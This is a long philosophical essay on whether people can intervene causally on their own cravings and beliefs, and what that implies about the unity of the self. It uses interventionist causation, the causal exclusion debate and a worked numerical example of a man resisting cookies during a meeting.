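# How agents control their own beliefs and desires, and what this shows about the unity of the self

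## The question, four cases and the terms needed to judge them

Self-intervention is an intervention on an agent's mental state by another part or capacity of the same agent. For example, a woman might make herself stop wanting a drug, much as an experimenter changes one variable to see what happens to another. The idea comes out of a long dispute in psychiatry over whether genes and brain chemistry explain mental illness from the bottom up, or whether things like religious belief and family ties can also affect the risk of falling ill from the top down. In *Top-down causation in psychiatric disorders* (2021), the psychiatrist Kendler and the philosopher of science Woodward defended top-down causes. They argued that people cannot directly adjust their own neurobiology but can alter their risk by acting on their own mental states or by choosing where and among whom they live. They added that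 this makes sense only if the self contains capacities that work at least partly independently of one another, which they call a non-unitary view of the self. If they are right, we can learn something about how minds are built from ordinary stories of people who give up a drug or a way of life.

### Four people

Their argument begins with four such stories.

Robert never drank, and his father was the reason. Harburg and colleagues, whom Kendler and Woodward cite, compared the drinking of parents in Tecumseh, Michigan, in 1960 with that of their adult children in 1977, and wrote about aversion to a parent's drinking as well as imitation of it. Unlike the other three, Robert had no drinking to stop. If the psychological explanation is correct, his risk of becoming a drinker changed. He most plausibly acted on his self-concept, his idea of the kind of man he was going to be.

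Jill used cocaine until her daughter saw her using it, and then she stopped. Her case is easier to examine than Robert's because we can compare her behavior before and after the change. The likely target of control here is desire, but her stopping has two possible explanations. Her craving may have faded, or it may have stayed as strong as ever but been outweighed by her desire not to let her child see her like that.

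Roseann changed her surroundings by entering a convent. Those surroundings could then produce much of the change in her, since a person living under a religious rule meets different people and has different things within reach. Kendler and Woodward count this as a way of altering one's own risk, but it is a different sort of act from Jill's. Someone who pours away the whisky changes what is in the cupboard, and any effect on the craving comes later, through that change. People often rearrange their surroundings for ordinary reasons, so Roseann's case probably offers the least support of the four for a self with independent parts.

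Charles gave up crime because his sister asked him to. His conduct changed, but it is harder to say whether any mental state changed too. He could have done as she asked while still wanting his old life, and then nobody would have intervened on his desires. Charles is an example of self-intervention only if the request led him to change a mental state behind his conduct. The best candidate is his self-concept, in which case he would have had to stop thinking of himself as a criminal.

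These stories are weak evidence that people can intervene on themselves, because Kendler and Woodward modified the vignettes and assume causation in them rather than establishing it. Jill may have been tiring of cocaine for months and been close to quitting when her daughter walked in. Women who enter convents may already be at lower risk before they apply. The stories are useful for illustrating what a self-intervention would look like if it existed, but they give doubters no reason to change their minds.

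### What an intervention is

An intervention is a change to one variable that comes from outside its usual causes and affects the outcome only through that variable. Flipping a light switch to turn on a lamp is an example, because the hand is not part of the circuit and affects the lamp only through the switch. In Woodward's theory of causation, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second.

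A free and deliberate act is not always a good test of whether one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why with the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the barometer's needle and also brings the storm, so needle and storm go together although neither causes the other. If an experimenter freely sets the needle by hand, but chooses the setting according to the air pressure, needle and storm will still go together. The act is useless as a test because the experimenter's choice depends on the same thing that brings storms.

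The same article describes a second way to go wrong. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because being given a drug cheers them up. The doctor's act affects their recovery, but not through any effect of the drug itself.

Both mistakes are easy to make about Jill. Suppose the cocaine had begun to make her ill, and the illness both dulled the craving and prompted her resolution to quit. Then her resolution resembles the experimenter's hand on the needle, because it was sincere and free but did not change the craving. Or suppose she announced her resolution and her family began to watch her. Then the watching kept her off cocaine, and her craving may not have changed at all. Woodward lists formal conditions that exclude such cases, but the plain definition is enough to show what those conditions are for.

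The standard example of a good intervention is the randomised trial. Left to themselves, patients of different ages tend to get different treatments, and age also affects health, so a raw comparison of treated and untreated patients misleads. In a trial a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, describe what the coin does in terms of probabilities. Before the trial, the probability of any combination of age, treatment and health is a product of three terms:

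P(age) × P(treatment | age) × P(health | age, treatment)

The upright bar means "given", so the middle term is the probability of a treatment given the patient's age. Assigning treatment by coin flip replaces that term with P(treatment | coin) and leaves the other two unchanged. Age no longer affects who gets treated. An intervention like this, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes, is called a hard intervention.

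A soft intervention leaves the usual causes in place and adds an independent source of change. In Eberhardt and Scheines's example, researchers want to know whether income affects health. They could hardly assign incomes at random, but they could add $10,000 a year to what some people already earn. Social background would still influence income. The term P(income | background) becomes P(income | background, supplement), and the other terms again stay the same.

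The difference matters for minds because hard interventions on mental states may be impossible. Eberhardt and Scheines report an argument for this by the philosopher John Campbell. One can bring a person to believe something, but the new belief will still depend on what the person believed and experienced before. If someone could install a belief unconnected to anything else in a person's head, we might wonder whether we were still dealing with the same person. Campbell's argument seems right at least for the four cases. Whatever Jill did to her craving, she did not detach it from her history with the drug, so if she intervened on it, the intervention was soft.

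Unlike a soft intervention, a hard one removes any correlation that a hidden common cause had produced, which is why doctors trust randomised trials. So describing Jill's resolution as a soft intervention does not settle whether illness caused both her resolution and her fading craving. We have to rule out the illness separately.

Soft interventions can be more efficient than hard ones, though. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment with independent soft interventions on several variables at once can reveal the whole causal structure among them, whereas hard interventions may take log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables. But the proof assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. Beliefs and desires constantly feed back on one another, and we were already worried about hidden common causes, so the result is little help in working out what happened to Jill.

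Eberhardt and Scheines require the source of an intervention to be exogenous. For brevity they write "uncaused", but they note that they have a weaker notion in mind, and only the weaker notion is useful when applied to people. A source of change is exogenous if it arises independently of the causes already affecting the state in question. Jill's resolution had causes, including her daughter, but it counts as exogenous if those causes were different from the ones already raising or lowering her craving.

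### Belief, desire, mechanism and self-regulation

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define believing something as regarding it as true. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. One rival theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. The choice between theories affects what we say about Jill. If she would no longer do anything to get cocaine but would still enjoy it, she has lost the desire on the action theory but not on the pleasure theory. Even on the action theory, her abstinence doesn't settle whether she has lost the desire, because a person can be disposed to do one thing and more strongly disposed to do another.

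On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. This report uses that definition because it leaves open whether the mind has parts that can change independently of each other. Woodward once proposed a stricter definition, on which an acceptable model of a mechanism must have components that can change independently. On that definition, calling the mind a mechanism already grants that it has such parts, before any case has been examined.

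Self-regulation is any process by which a system keeps or brings its own states within limits, deliberately or not. Psychologists often use the word about this broadly. For example, *Impaired Learning From Errors and Punishments and Maladaptive Avoidance* counts both automatic reactions and deliberate strategies as self-regulation. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* explains that self-control involves a conflict between goals. Self-regulation need not involve one, so self-control is the narrower term. Jill's case looks like self-control, but Robert's may not be if he was never tempted.

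### The argument for independent parts

The standard theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to the philosopher Donald Davidson, helps show why these cases bear on the unity of the self. On this theory, an event is an intentional action because the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. When Jill reaches for the cocaine, her desire for it helps to cause the reaching. But when she acts against that desire, some mental state of hers must cause that action too, and it can hardly be the same desire.

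Philosophers have made several proposals about what the agent is. Harry Frankfurt pointed to second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as Jill's desire not to want cocaine. David Velleman thought this left a gap, since a person can disown almost any motive. He looked for a motive that nobody could disown and that could therefore play the role of the agent, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. Mele's reply seems correct, and it is a reason to be careful with the word "part". If Jill has parts that work independently, they may be only capacities, such as the capacity to crave and the capacity to take stock of one's life, rather than little people with plans of their own. Kendler and Woodward require only capacities.

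Their case can now be set out in four lines:

1. Some people intervene on their own mental states.
2. An intervention on a mental state needs a source of change that is independent of that state's usual causes.
3. In self-intervention, that source lies within the agent.
4. So the agent has parts that are at least partly independent of one another.

The conclusion follows if "part" means no more than a capacity or a state. But the argument can also be run in reverse. A philosopher who is certain that the self is a single undivided thing can accept lines 2 and 3, reject the conclusion, and infer that nobody ever really intervenes on their own mind and that Jill merely changed in the ordinary way. Defending the argument therefore requires evidence for self-intervention that does not already assume a divided self.

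Most of the later steps therefore concern the claim that people intervene on their own mental states. Testing it requires identifying which state changed and finding the control variable, a variable whose settings change the outcome systematically, whatever the underlying details. (Kendler and Woodward compare it to the tuning dial of a radio.) It also requires distinguishing self-intervention from ordinary self-regulation, since many systems correct their own states and no one thinks they have divided selves. Belief and desire need separate treatment because the obstacles to changing them at will are different. Experiments can show how much control people have over their internal states.

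The check on independence uses Woodward's formal conditions to test whether the source of change is independent. It also bears on whether the source lies within the agent, which is not obvious, because Jill's daughter and Charles's sister are other people. If the daughter's arrival changed Jill's craving directly, as a fright might, then the daughter intervened, though unintentionally, and we learn nothing from it about Jill's inner parts. Kendler and Woodward need the arrival to have worked through something in Jill, presumably her attachment to her child, that could act on the craving from outside the craving's own causes. Whether that something is a separate decision-maker or one more consideration in a single mind depends on which model of the agent we choose.

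Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "unity" means, because a self could have partly independent capacities and still be one self in some legitimate sense.

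## Choosing the mental state and the variable that controls it

To judge a case like Jill's, we must first name three variables: the mental state that supposedly changed, whatever changed it, and the outcome. For Jill, the mental state may be her craving, and what changed it may be her resolution to quit. The outcome is how much cocaine she uses. Each variable needs at least two possible values, so "Jill's craving" has to mean something like its strength on a given day, not merely the fact that she has one.

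These variables form a chain in which the resolution has to change the craving, and the change in craving has to change the drug use. Each link needs separate evidence. If Jill's craving never faded and was only outweighed, then craving was the wrong mental state to choose. Some other state may have changed, such as how much her daughter's opinion mattered to her, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

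### What makes something a control variable

Woodward's criterion for causation is easy to meet. A radio's circuits are a cause of its sound because hitting them with a hammer would change the sound, but hitting them is not a useful way to tune the radio.

John Campbell, in papers from 2008 and 2010, asked for more than this. He compared finding the right level at which to describe a complex system to finding its control panel. Bassi (2013) reports in *Interventionism and the Exclusion Problem* that Campbell requires interventions on a control variable to make "large, specific and systematic" differences to the outcome. A radio's dials meet this standard because each position gives a particular station or volume, whereas poking at the circuits changes the sound in no orderly way. A listener's account of a talk Campbell gave in Oxford, *campbell's causal control criteria*, adds that a control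 variable contains no needless detail, its settings cover the whole range of effects, more of it produces more of the effect, and we can easily work out its value. The third of these can't be a strict requirement, since a light switch controls a lamp with only two positions. A resolution to quit may also control behavior while having only two settings.

Campbell also drew the much bolder conclusion that only control variables are causes. He imagined a Martian physicist who knows all the physics of human bodies but has no idea that people have minds. Every Friday at 11am, some of these bodies gather in one room for a colloquium. The Martian can find no physical variable whose settings systematically shift the time of the gathering, and might conclude that the gathering is an accident. But the time and place everyone agreed on is a psychological variable that does shift it. So, Campbell argued,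 the gathering has a psychological cause and no physical one.

Bassi objects that this makes causation depend on what we are curious about. In her view, if we ask why the colloquium happens at all, rather than why it happens at 11 and not at noon, the total state of everyone's nervous system does qualify as a control variable. Her example is doubtful, since most changes to the participants' neurons would have no orderly relation to whether they meet. She is right, though, that a variable can control one outcome and not another. This seems harmless as long as we specify the outcome first, because what controls the hour of the colloquium doesn't depend on our curiosity.

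It is hard to accept that brains play no part in causing colloquia, and Woodward avoids saying so. Bassi explains that, for Woodward, brain states still count as causes, and considerations like Campbell's only help us pick out the more informative ones. This account is enough for judging self-intervention, where we want to know whether Jill had a usable way to change her craving.

Campbell's criteria apply to radios as much as to people, so they leave open what it takes for a person to be the one in control. Adina Roskies takes up that question in *Don't panic* (2012), which answers philosophers who think, roughly, that people are not free unless they are the ultimate source of what they do. She sketches a compatibilist notion of self-authorship and control, meaning that people could have such control even if everything they do has earlier causes. On a view like this, Jill could still be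 the author of the change even though her daughter prompted her resolution. Causation alone doesn't settle authorship, since a blow to the head might also have ended the craving, and no one would credit Jill for that.

### The announcement, the warning, the voucher and the gas

Kendler and Woodward's examples show how someone can control a mental state without knowing anything about the brain. One example is a professor's announcement to a class that, say, Thursday's meeting will be in Room 12. The mental state is the students' belief about the room, the control variable is the content of the announcement, and the outcome is where the students go. If the professor had said Room 14, they would have gone there instead. The professor can say it aloud or write it on the board with the same result, although sound and light reach the brain by different routes. The differences in wiring between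 the students' brains don't matter either.

A shouted warning about a hole is an example where it is easier to pick the wrong mental state. A walker who hears "Look out, there's a hole!" may stop because of a new belief about the hole, or just because the loud noise is startling. Campbell's demand for specificity helps to tell these apart. A startle would produce the same movement wherever the hole was said to be, so if the walker steps left on hearing that the hole is on the right, and right on hearing that it is on the left, the content of the warning controls the step.

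Contingency management, a treatment for drug use, rewards patients, often with vouchers, for samples that test clean. The clinic sets the reward, and the outcome is the patient's drug use, but it is less clear which mental state connects them. The vouchers might weaken the desire for the drug, or they might leave that desire unchanged and give the patient something else to want. Varying the value of the voucher would show whether bigger rewards bring more abstinence, but even a perfect relation would not establish which mental state was involved, so we would have to measure craving separately.

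In these three examples, someone other than the subject operates the control. The examples are good evidence that people can change mental states by psychological means, but they don't show that people can change their own this way. To apply the lesson of contingency management to Jill, we have to assume she can do for herself what a clinic does for its patients. This is difficult because she also controls the reward. She might promise herself a holiday after a clean month, but nothing stops her from taking it even if she doesn't stay clean.

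Kendler and Woodward also use a comparison from physics. A heat bath is something large, such as a tank of water, whose temperature barely changes when it warms or cools something small. A flask of gas in the tank soon comes to the temperature of the water. For a simple gas such as helium, the average kinetic energy of a particle depends only on the temperature:

average kinetic energy = (3/2) × k × T

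Here T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. An experimenter sets the average by setting T. But a litre of gas at room temperature contains more than 10²² particles, and the experimenter doesn't set the speed of any one of them. The particles exchange energy whenever they collide, and a vast number of arrangements have the same average.

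The experimenter does affect the particles, because warming the gas raises their average speed. But the experimenter can't choose which particle will have which speed. Similarly, if Jill makes her craving fade, she changes her brain, but she can't pick out a neuron and set its state.

### One desire, many brain states

The comparison works only if a desire, like a temperature, can stay the same while the details underneath it vary. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different physical states can make up the same mental state. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, illustrate it with an experiment that Woodward had discussed earlier. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used the neurons' average firing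 rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate, so a monkey can intend to reach for the same piece of fruit on two occasions while its individual neurons fire differently.

This helps explain why people can control a desire but not the neurons that realise it. A reason, a promise or a reward can change what someone wants, but many patterns of neural firing could realise the new desire equally well. The person has no reason to favour one pattern over the others and could not tell which had occurred.

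The comparison with a gas is limited, however. Physicists can derive the relation between temperature and the motion of particles, but nobody has a similar formula for craving, and the word may well cover several states that respond to different things. The heat bath shows that it is possible, and ordinary, to control a system at a higher level without controlling its details, but we have to study craving to find out whether it can be controlled this way.

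### Does the brain state leave the desire anything to do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave an argument that threatens every case of this kind. If it works, desires never cause actions, and there would be little point in Jill's changing hers. It relies on supervenience, the relation in which a higher-level state cannot change without some change in the lower-level states that realise it. Applied to Jill's reaching for the cocaine, the argument runs as follows:

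1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. So some brain state of Jill's is sufficient for her reaching.
3. Her desire supervenes on that brain state but is not identical to it.
4. If a state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on that state also causes the effect.
5. So her desire does not cause her reaching.

Line 4 is known as the exclusion principle. Without it, Kim thought, we would have to say that every action has two sufficient causes, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment. Unlike the two assassins, however, the desire and the brain state are not independent of each other. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* quotes Kim asking what entitles the mental state to "a free ride on the causal chain" that starts from the brain state. One could avoid this problem by saying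 that the desire is the brain state, but multiple realisation makes that difficult, since Jill could have the same desire with her neurons in a different state.

List and Menzies reply that a property can be sufficient for an effect without causing it, because causes make a difference to their effects. On their definition, one property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the second is present when the first is present and absent when the first is absent.

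They illustrate the definition with a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150mg and recovers. "A dose above 50mg" did not make the difference, because a patient who takes 100mg stays ill. Nor did "a dose of exactly 150mg", because a patient who takes 200mg also recovers. "A dose of at least 150mg" did make the difference, because patients recover at any such dose and stay ill at lower ones. Philosophers call such a cause proportional to its effect, meaning that it contains just enough detail to account for the effect.

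The monkey's exact pattern of firing is like the dose of exactly 150mg. If that pattern had not occurred, the monkey might have had the same intention with a slightly different pattern, and it would still have reached for the fruit. So the intention, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference. On this reasoning the mental cause can exclude the physical one, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. List and Menzies claim this only for cases where the effect would have followed however the brain had realised the intention. Where the details of the realisation matter, the mental state and the brain state can both be causes. So in their view the exclusion principle is sometimes true and sometimes false, and we can find out which only from facts about the particular system.

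Bassi points out a gap in this reply. It assumes that if the exact pattern had been absent, another pattern realising the same intention would have taken its place. But the monkey might have had no such intention. In that case the exact pattern also passes the test, so whether it counts as a cause depends on which situations we regard as similar. Woodward's version doesn't need the assumption. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) holds that properties can be causes even though they supervene on other properties and are not identical to them. Woodward can therefore count the desire as a cause without denying that the brain state is one too. This seems the better reply, since it would be odd if the success of neuroscience depended on what a monkey's brain would have done instead.

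### Baumgartner's objection

Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's theory, taken literally, rules out mental causes on its own. One of its formal conditions requires an intervention on Jill's desire to be statistically independent of anything that causes her reaching by a route that bypasses the desire. This condition excludes hidden common causes such as her illness. But her brain state also causes her reaching by a route that bypasses the desire, because a desire is not an effect of the brain state that realises it. By supervenience, any change to her desire comes with a change to her brain state, so nothing can change the desire while remaining independent of the brain state. No intervention on the desire is therefore possible. Since a variable in Woodward's theory is a cause only if an intervention on it is possible, the desire does not cause the reaching.

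Baumgartner's argument assumes only that the action has some physical cause, whereas Kim's also assumes that the cause is sufficient. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* explains that leaving the brain out of the diagram doesn't avoid the argument, because Woodward's original definition requires independence from other causes whether or not anyone has listed them.

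Woodward (2022) responds in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* by dropping the demand that an intervention on a mental state leave its physical base unchanged. He argues that such an intervention changes the base at the same time, in a way that fits the change in the mental state. The base is not a confounder, a separate factor that might mislead us about what caused what. Nobody can warm a gas in a heat bath while keeping the motion of every particle the same, but it would be absurd to conclude that temperature never affects anything. Jill's illness, by contrast, is a separate factor, because it could have come and gone without any resolution to quit.

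Baumgartner grants that revised definitions like Woodward's no longer rule out mental causes, but he points out that many philosophers also hoped experiments would show that mental states have effects of their own. If every intervention on a desire is also a change to the brain, then changing the desire cannot by itself show that the desire, rather than the brain state, caused the effect. Kendler and Woodward don't need such an experiment, however. Their argument requires that Jill could change her drug use by changing her craving, and it allows her neurons to be involved at every step.

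The dispute has since turned to the mathematics of causal networks. Gebharter rebuilt the exclusion argument using the probabilistic diagrams on which interventionism relies. Stern and Eva, in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, object that his version needs assumptions for which he gives no good reason. More recently, Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, examines the premise that supervenience is a strict relation. If a desire could sometimes change with no change in the brain, Baumgartner's argument would fail, but most physicalists would be reluctant to accept this to save mental causes.

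Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, says that if she had to bet on a reply to the exclusion argument, it would be Woodward's. But she worries that even if he is right, a problem remains for states that philosophers define by their effects. Suppose pain is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and that typically makes people say "ouch". Then saying that pain caused the "ouch" is rather like saying that a pill caused sleep because it had the power to cause sleep. The action theory of desire has the same problem. If wanting cocaine is being disposed to do what one thinks will get it, the desire hardly explains why Jill looks for some.

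Beebee doesn't think this would be a disaster, because mental properties could still be useful in explanation and in practice. But her worry suggests that we need evidence of the mental state other than the outcome. If the only evidence that Jill's craving faded is that she stopped using cocaine, we have observed two variables and are assuming the third. Jill's reports of what she felt would help, as would her reaction when an old friend offers her cocaine.

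### Control over actions and control over desires

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also uses difference-making to explain free will. The paper sets out three conditions that are meant to apply to people and machines alike. The agent must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and it must have causal control, which means that those beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of what it does. List argues that a machine's construction doesn't disqualify it, since human beings are made of cells that have no minds either. We should ask whether treating the system as an agent that makes choices and controls its actions explains its behaviour well.

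List's third condition concerns the link from mental state to action and doesn't require control over the mental state itself. He explicitly rejects the idea that free agents must control everything that shaped their preferences and beliefs. A man who smokes because he wants to, and who would stop if he stopped wanting to, may meet all three conditions without any control over that desire. So a person or an AI system could have free will in List's sense without ever intervening on itself.

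A craving may reliably control someone's behaviour, with stronger cravings leading to more drug use, while the person still lacks control. List denies that people who act out of compulsion have free will. Calling a craving a control variable for drug use means that one would have to act on the craving to change the drug use, not that the person who has the craving is able to do so.

### Too fine, too coarse or only correlated

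A variable is too fine if it includes details that make no difference. The exact firing of Jill's neurons is one example, but psychological descriptions can have the same fault. If we say that she quit because of a resolution she made in the kitchen on a Tuesday, we should ask whether one made in the car on Wednesday would have worked as well. In slides for a talk, Woodward says that the right level is always an empirical matter and that it is a mistake to expect lower-level variables always to improve an explanation. Sometimes, though, a finer variable does help. If Jill craves cocaine only when she is with certain friends, that is what she most needs to know, and the overall strength of her craving doesn't show it.

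It is harder to avoid choosing a variable that is too coarse. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism puts too few limits on which variables we may use, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or recommends ones so abstract that they are almost empty. For example, a variable could have two values: Jill is in a condition that will lead her to quit, or she is not. This variable always meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, but it explains nothing. We can exclude it by requiring a variable whose value we could discover before we knew the outcome. That rule is sensible for judging cases, but it hardly answers Franklin-Hall's objection that interventionism itself doesn't supply the limits.

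Other variables only correlate with the outcome. A barometer's needle is related to storms in a specific and systematic way, which is why Campbell's criteria concern what happens when someone intervenes on a variable, not what we observe without intervening. Suppose Jill deleted her dealer's number in the same week that her craving faded. Deleting it may have helped by putting the drug further out of reach, or she may have deleted it because she had already lost interest. To find out, we would need to know what happens when she deletes the number while her craving is still at full strength.

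## Checking that the controlling part is independent

To learn what deleting the dealer's number does while Jill's craving is at full strength, we need a case where something other than a fading craving caused her to delete it. The same is true of her resolution, or anything else in her that might be doing the controlling. Woodward's theory includes conditions for checking this, which are easier to apply to a smaller temptation than cocaine.

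Ben is in a long meeting with a plate of cookies in front of him. He has committed to not eating any, so he keeps his eyes on the speaker, and the cookies tempt him less than they would if he stared at them. If this is self-intervention, his commitment intervenes on his attention. The outcome is the pull of the cookies, or how strongly he wants one at that moment. The pull also depends on his craving, the general appetite for sweet things he had before the meeting.

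### Woodward's four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions on an intervention. For Ben they come to this:

1. His commitment is the only cause of his attention.
2. His commitment does not affect the pull by a route that bypasses his attention.
3. Nothing that affects the pull by a route bypassing his attention also causes his commitment.
4. His commitment leaves every other cause of the pull unchanged, except for causes that lie on the path from commitment through attention to pull.

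Ben can't meet the first condition, because the smell of the cookies and the sight of a colleague taking one draw his attention whatever he has resolved. This condition describes a hard intervention, and minds probably allow only soft ones. A soft intervention requires only that his commitment be uncorrelated with the other causes of his attention. His commitment wouldn't meet even this requirement if he made resolutions only when the cookies were wrapped and had no smell.

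The second condition fails if Ben feels proud of making the resolution, and his pride makes him want cookies less even while he is looking at them. He is then like the patients who recovered because being given a useless drug cheered them up. The third fails if he has just eaten a large lunch, which both dulls his appetite and makes resolutions easy.

The fourth condition is violated if his commitment also leads him to fetch coffee, and the coffee reduces his craving. The pull then weakens only partly because of his attention. This overlaps with the second condition, since changing another cause of the pull is one way of bypassing attention. But if his craving dies down because he looks away for ten minutes, there is no violation, since that change came about through his attention.

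Two of these requirements concern where the commitment comes from, and the argument for independent parts depends mainly on them. The commitment must not share causes with the pull, and it must not track the other causes of attention. The remaining requirements concern what else the commitment does.

None of the conditions requires a person or a purpose, so a fire alarm that took Ben's mind off the cookies could meet them all. Meeting the conditions can therefore show that a source of change is independent, but not that Ben acted deliberately or even that the source was inside him.

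The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's more permissive notion of intervention, in which we suppose that a variable takes a new value without asking what could give it that value. This helps with a claim like "the moon's gravity causes the tides". Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides in other ways, but we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change without those disturbances. The notion helps less with Ben. We can suppose that anyone's attention is set to zero, but Ben can intervene on himself only if something in him can actually move his attention. And nobody has a theory of craving good enough to predict the result without trying it.

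### Changing one mechanism and leaving the rest alone

A causal system is modular if one of its mechanisms can change while the others work as before. In Pearl's models, each equation represents a separate mechanism, and an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged.

We can write this for Ben with probabilities. Let S be his craving, G his commitment, A his attention to the cookies and P their pull. Since P is taken, Pr stands for probability. If his commitment doesn't depend on his craving, the probability of any combination of the four is

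Pr(S) × Pr(G) × Pr(A | G, S) × Pr(P | S, A)

Now suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each meeting to decide whether to put a lid on the plate, and suppose the lid completely determines how much attention Ben pays to the cookies. The product becomes

Pr(S) × Pr(G) × Pr(A | coin) × Pr(P | S, A)

This is a hard intervention, like the coin toss in a drug trial. Modularity is the claim that the other three terms stay the same. If covering the plate made Ben crave the cookies more, Pr(S) would also change and modularity would fail.

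When Ben does the controlling himself, his commitment switches the mechanism for his attention from Pr(A | G = 0, S) to Pr(A | G = 1, S). The switch must not change his craving or how the pull depends on craving and attention.

### A worked example

Suppose the pull is craving multiplied by attention:

P = S × A

Craving runs from 0 to 10 and attention from 0 to 1. Commitment is 1 when Ben is committed and 0 when he isn't. We invented the numbers to compare three ways commitment might be related to craving.

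Ben's commitment might be steady, with the same effect on his attention however strong his craving is:

A = 0.9 − 0.6G

Commitment lowers his attention from 0.9 to 0.3, which reduces the pull by two thirds however strong the craving is. At a craving of 10 the pull falls from 9 to 3, and at a craving of 5 it falls from 4.5 to 1.5.

Or his commitment might fade, losing its grip as the craving grows:

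A = 0.9 − 0.6G(1 − S/10)

At a craving of 5, the pull now falls from 4.5 to 3. At a craving of 10, the bracket equals zero, so his attention stays at 0.9 and the pull stays at 9.

| Craving | Pull without commitment | Pull with steady commitment | Pull with fading commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 6.24 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

Fading commitment removes about half of the pull at a craving of 2, a third at 5 and an eighth at 8. Ben may be as committed at 10 as he was at 2, and his commitment may have a source separate from his craving. But the effect of that commitment depends on how strong the craving is. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can resist a desire while it is their strongest, and Ben's success at a craving of 5 is not evidence for either side.

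Finally, Ben might be a fair-weather resolver. His commitment works as well as steady commitment, but he has it only when his craving is below 5. If his craving is 2, 4, 6 and 8 at four meetings, he is committed at the first two, where the pull is 0.6 and 1.2, an average of 0.9. He is uncommitted at the other two, where the pull is 5.4 and 7.2, an average of 6.3. Commitment therefore seems to reduce the pull by 5.4 points.

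If a coin flip had determined when he was committed, the average pull over those levels of craving would have been 1.5 with commitment and 4.5 without, a difference of 3. The other 2.4 points arise because he makes his resolutions on days when his craving is low. His commitment violates the third condition, since craving affects whether he commits and also directly affects the pull.

We could not discover this by watching him. Suppose that Ben's attention wanders off the cookies whenever his craving is below 5, and that his commitment does nothing. The pull at each of the four meetings would be the same as if his commitment worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that two sets of equations can imply all the same correlations but different effects of an intervention. So even an honest diary of Ben's resolutions and temptations would not settle whether the resolutions helped.

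A friend could settle it by asking Ben for a promise on mornings chosen by coin toss. If the promises make him more committed even on days of strong craving, they are a soft intervention on his commitment. The friend would then check which variables change. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes the pattern to expect when one variable causes a second, which causes a third. Changing the first alters both others, changing the second alters only the third, and changing the third alters neither. In Ben's case, the promises should change his attention and the pull, while the lid on the plate should change the pull but not his commitment.

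The friend could also miss a real effect. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) calls an intervention strong only if its effect is large enough relative to the noise for a statistical test to detect it in a limited sample. At a craving of 8, fading commitment lowers the pull by less than one point. If the pull varies by two or three points from day to day for other reasons, the friend might conclude from a few weeks of promises that commitment has no effect at that level.

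Fair-weather Ben is still a modular system, because the friend's promises can separate his commitment from his craving without changing how either works, but he doesn't separate them himself. To intervene on himself, he needs a mechanism that can change separately and a source of change within him that doesn't merely follow his craving.

Independence therefore comes in degrees. It depends on how closely his commitment follows his craving and on how well his commitment keeps its effect as the craving rises, and he might do well on one measure and badly on the other. This fits Kendler and Woodward's claim, which is only that our mental capacities are partially independent. But that claim is easy to satisfy, since even fading commitment shows some independence. Anyone who claims that a person can control a craving should specify the range of craving strength over which the claim holds.

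### The causes of the commitment

Ben's commitment has causes of its own. Perhaps his doctor warned him about sugar. One could object that a commitment caused by earlier events controls nothing, or that an earlier commitment must have produced this one, and so on without end.

Similarly, a doctor's salary, training and childhood all help to explain why the doctor runs a drug trial, but they bias the trial only if they affect who gets the drug in a way that is connected with who would have recovered anyway. The causes of Ben's commitment can likewise go back to before he was born, as long as the commitment meets the third condition. He doesn't need a further act of commitment to start the series.

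Some shared causes are harmless. A strict upbringing might have given Ben both his sweet tooth and his willpower, which would produce a correlation between craving and commitment if we compared him with people raised differently. But his upbringing is fixed, so it can't by itself explain why his commitment and craving rise or fall together from day to day.

Lange and Kording (2025) go further in *Causality in the human niche*, arguing that an agent can usefully model its actions as interventions even if earlier conditions settled the outcomes, and whether or not the actions are independent of the agent's surroundings. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to flip a light switch, but it is too lenient for judging Ben. The fair-weather resolver could also treat each of his resolutions as an intervention, and he would overestimate what they achieve.

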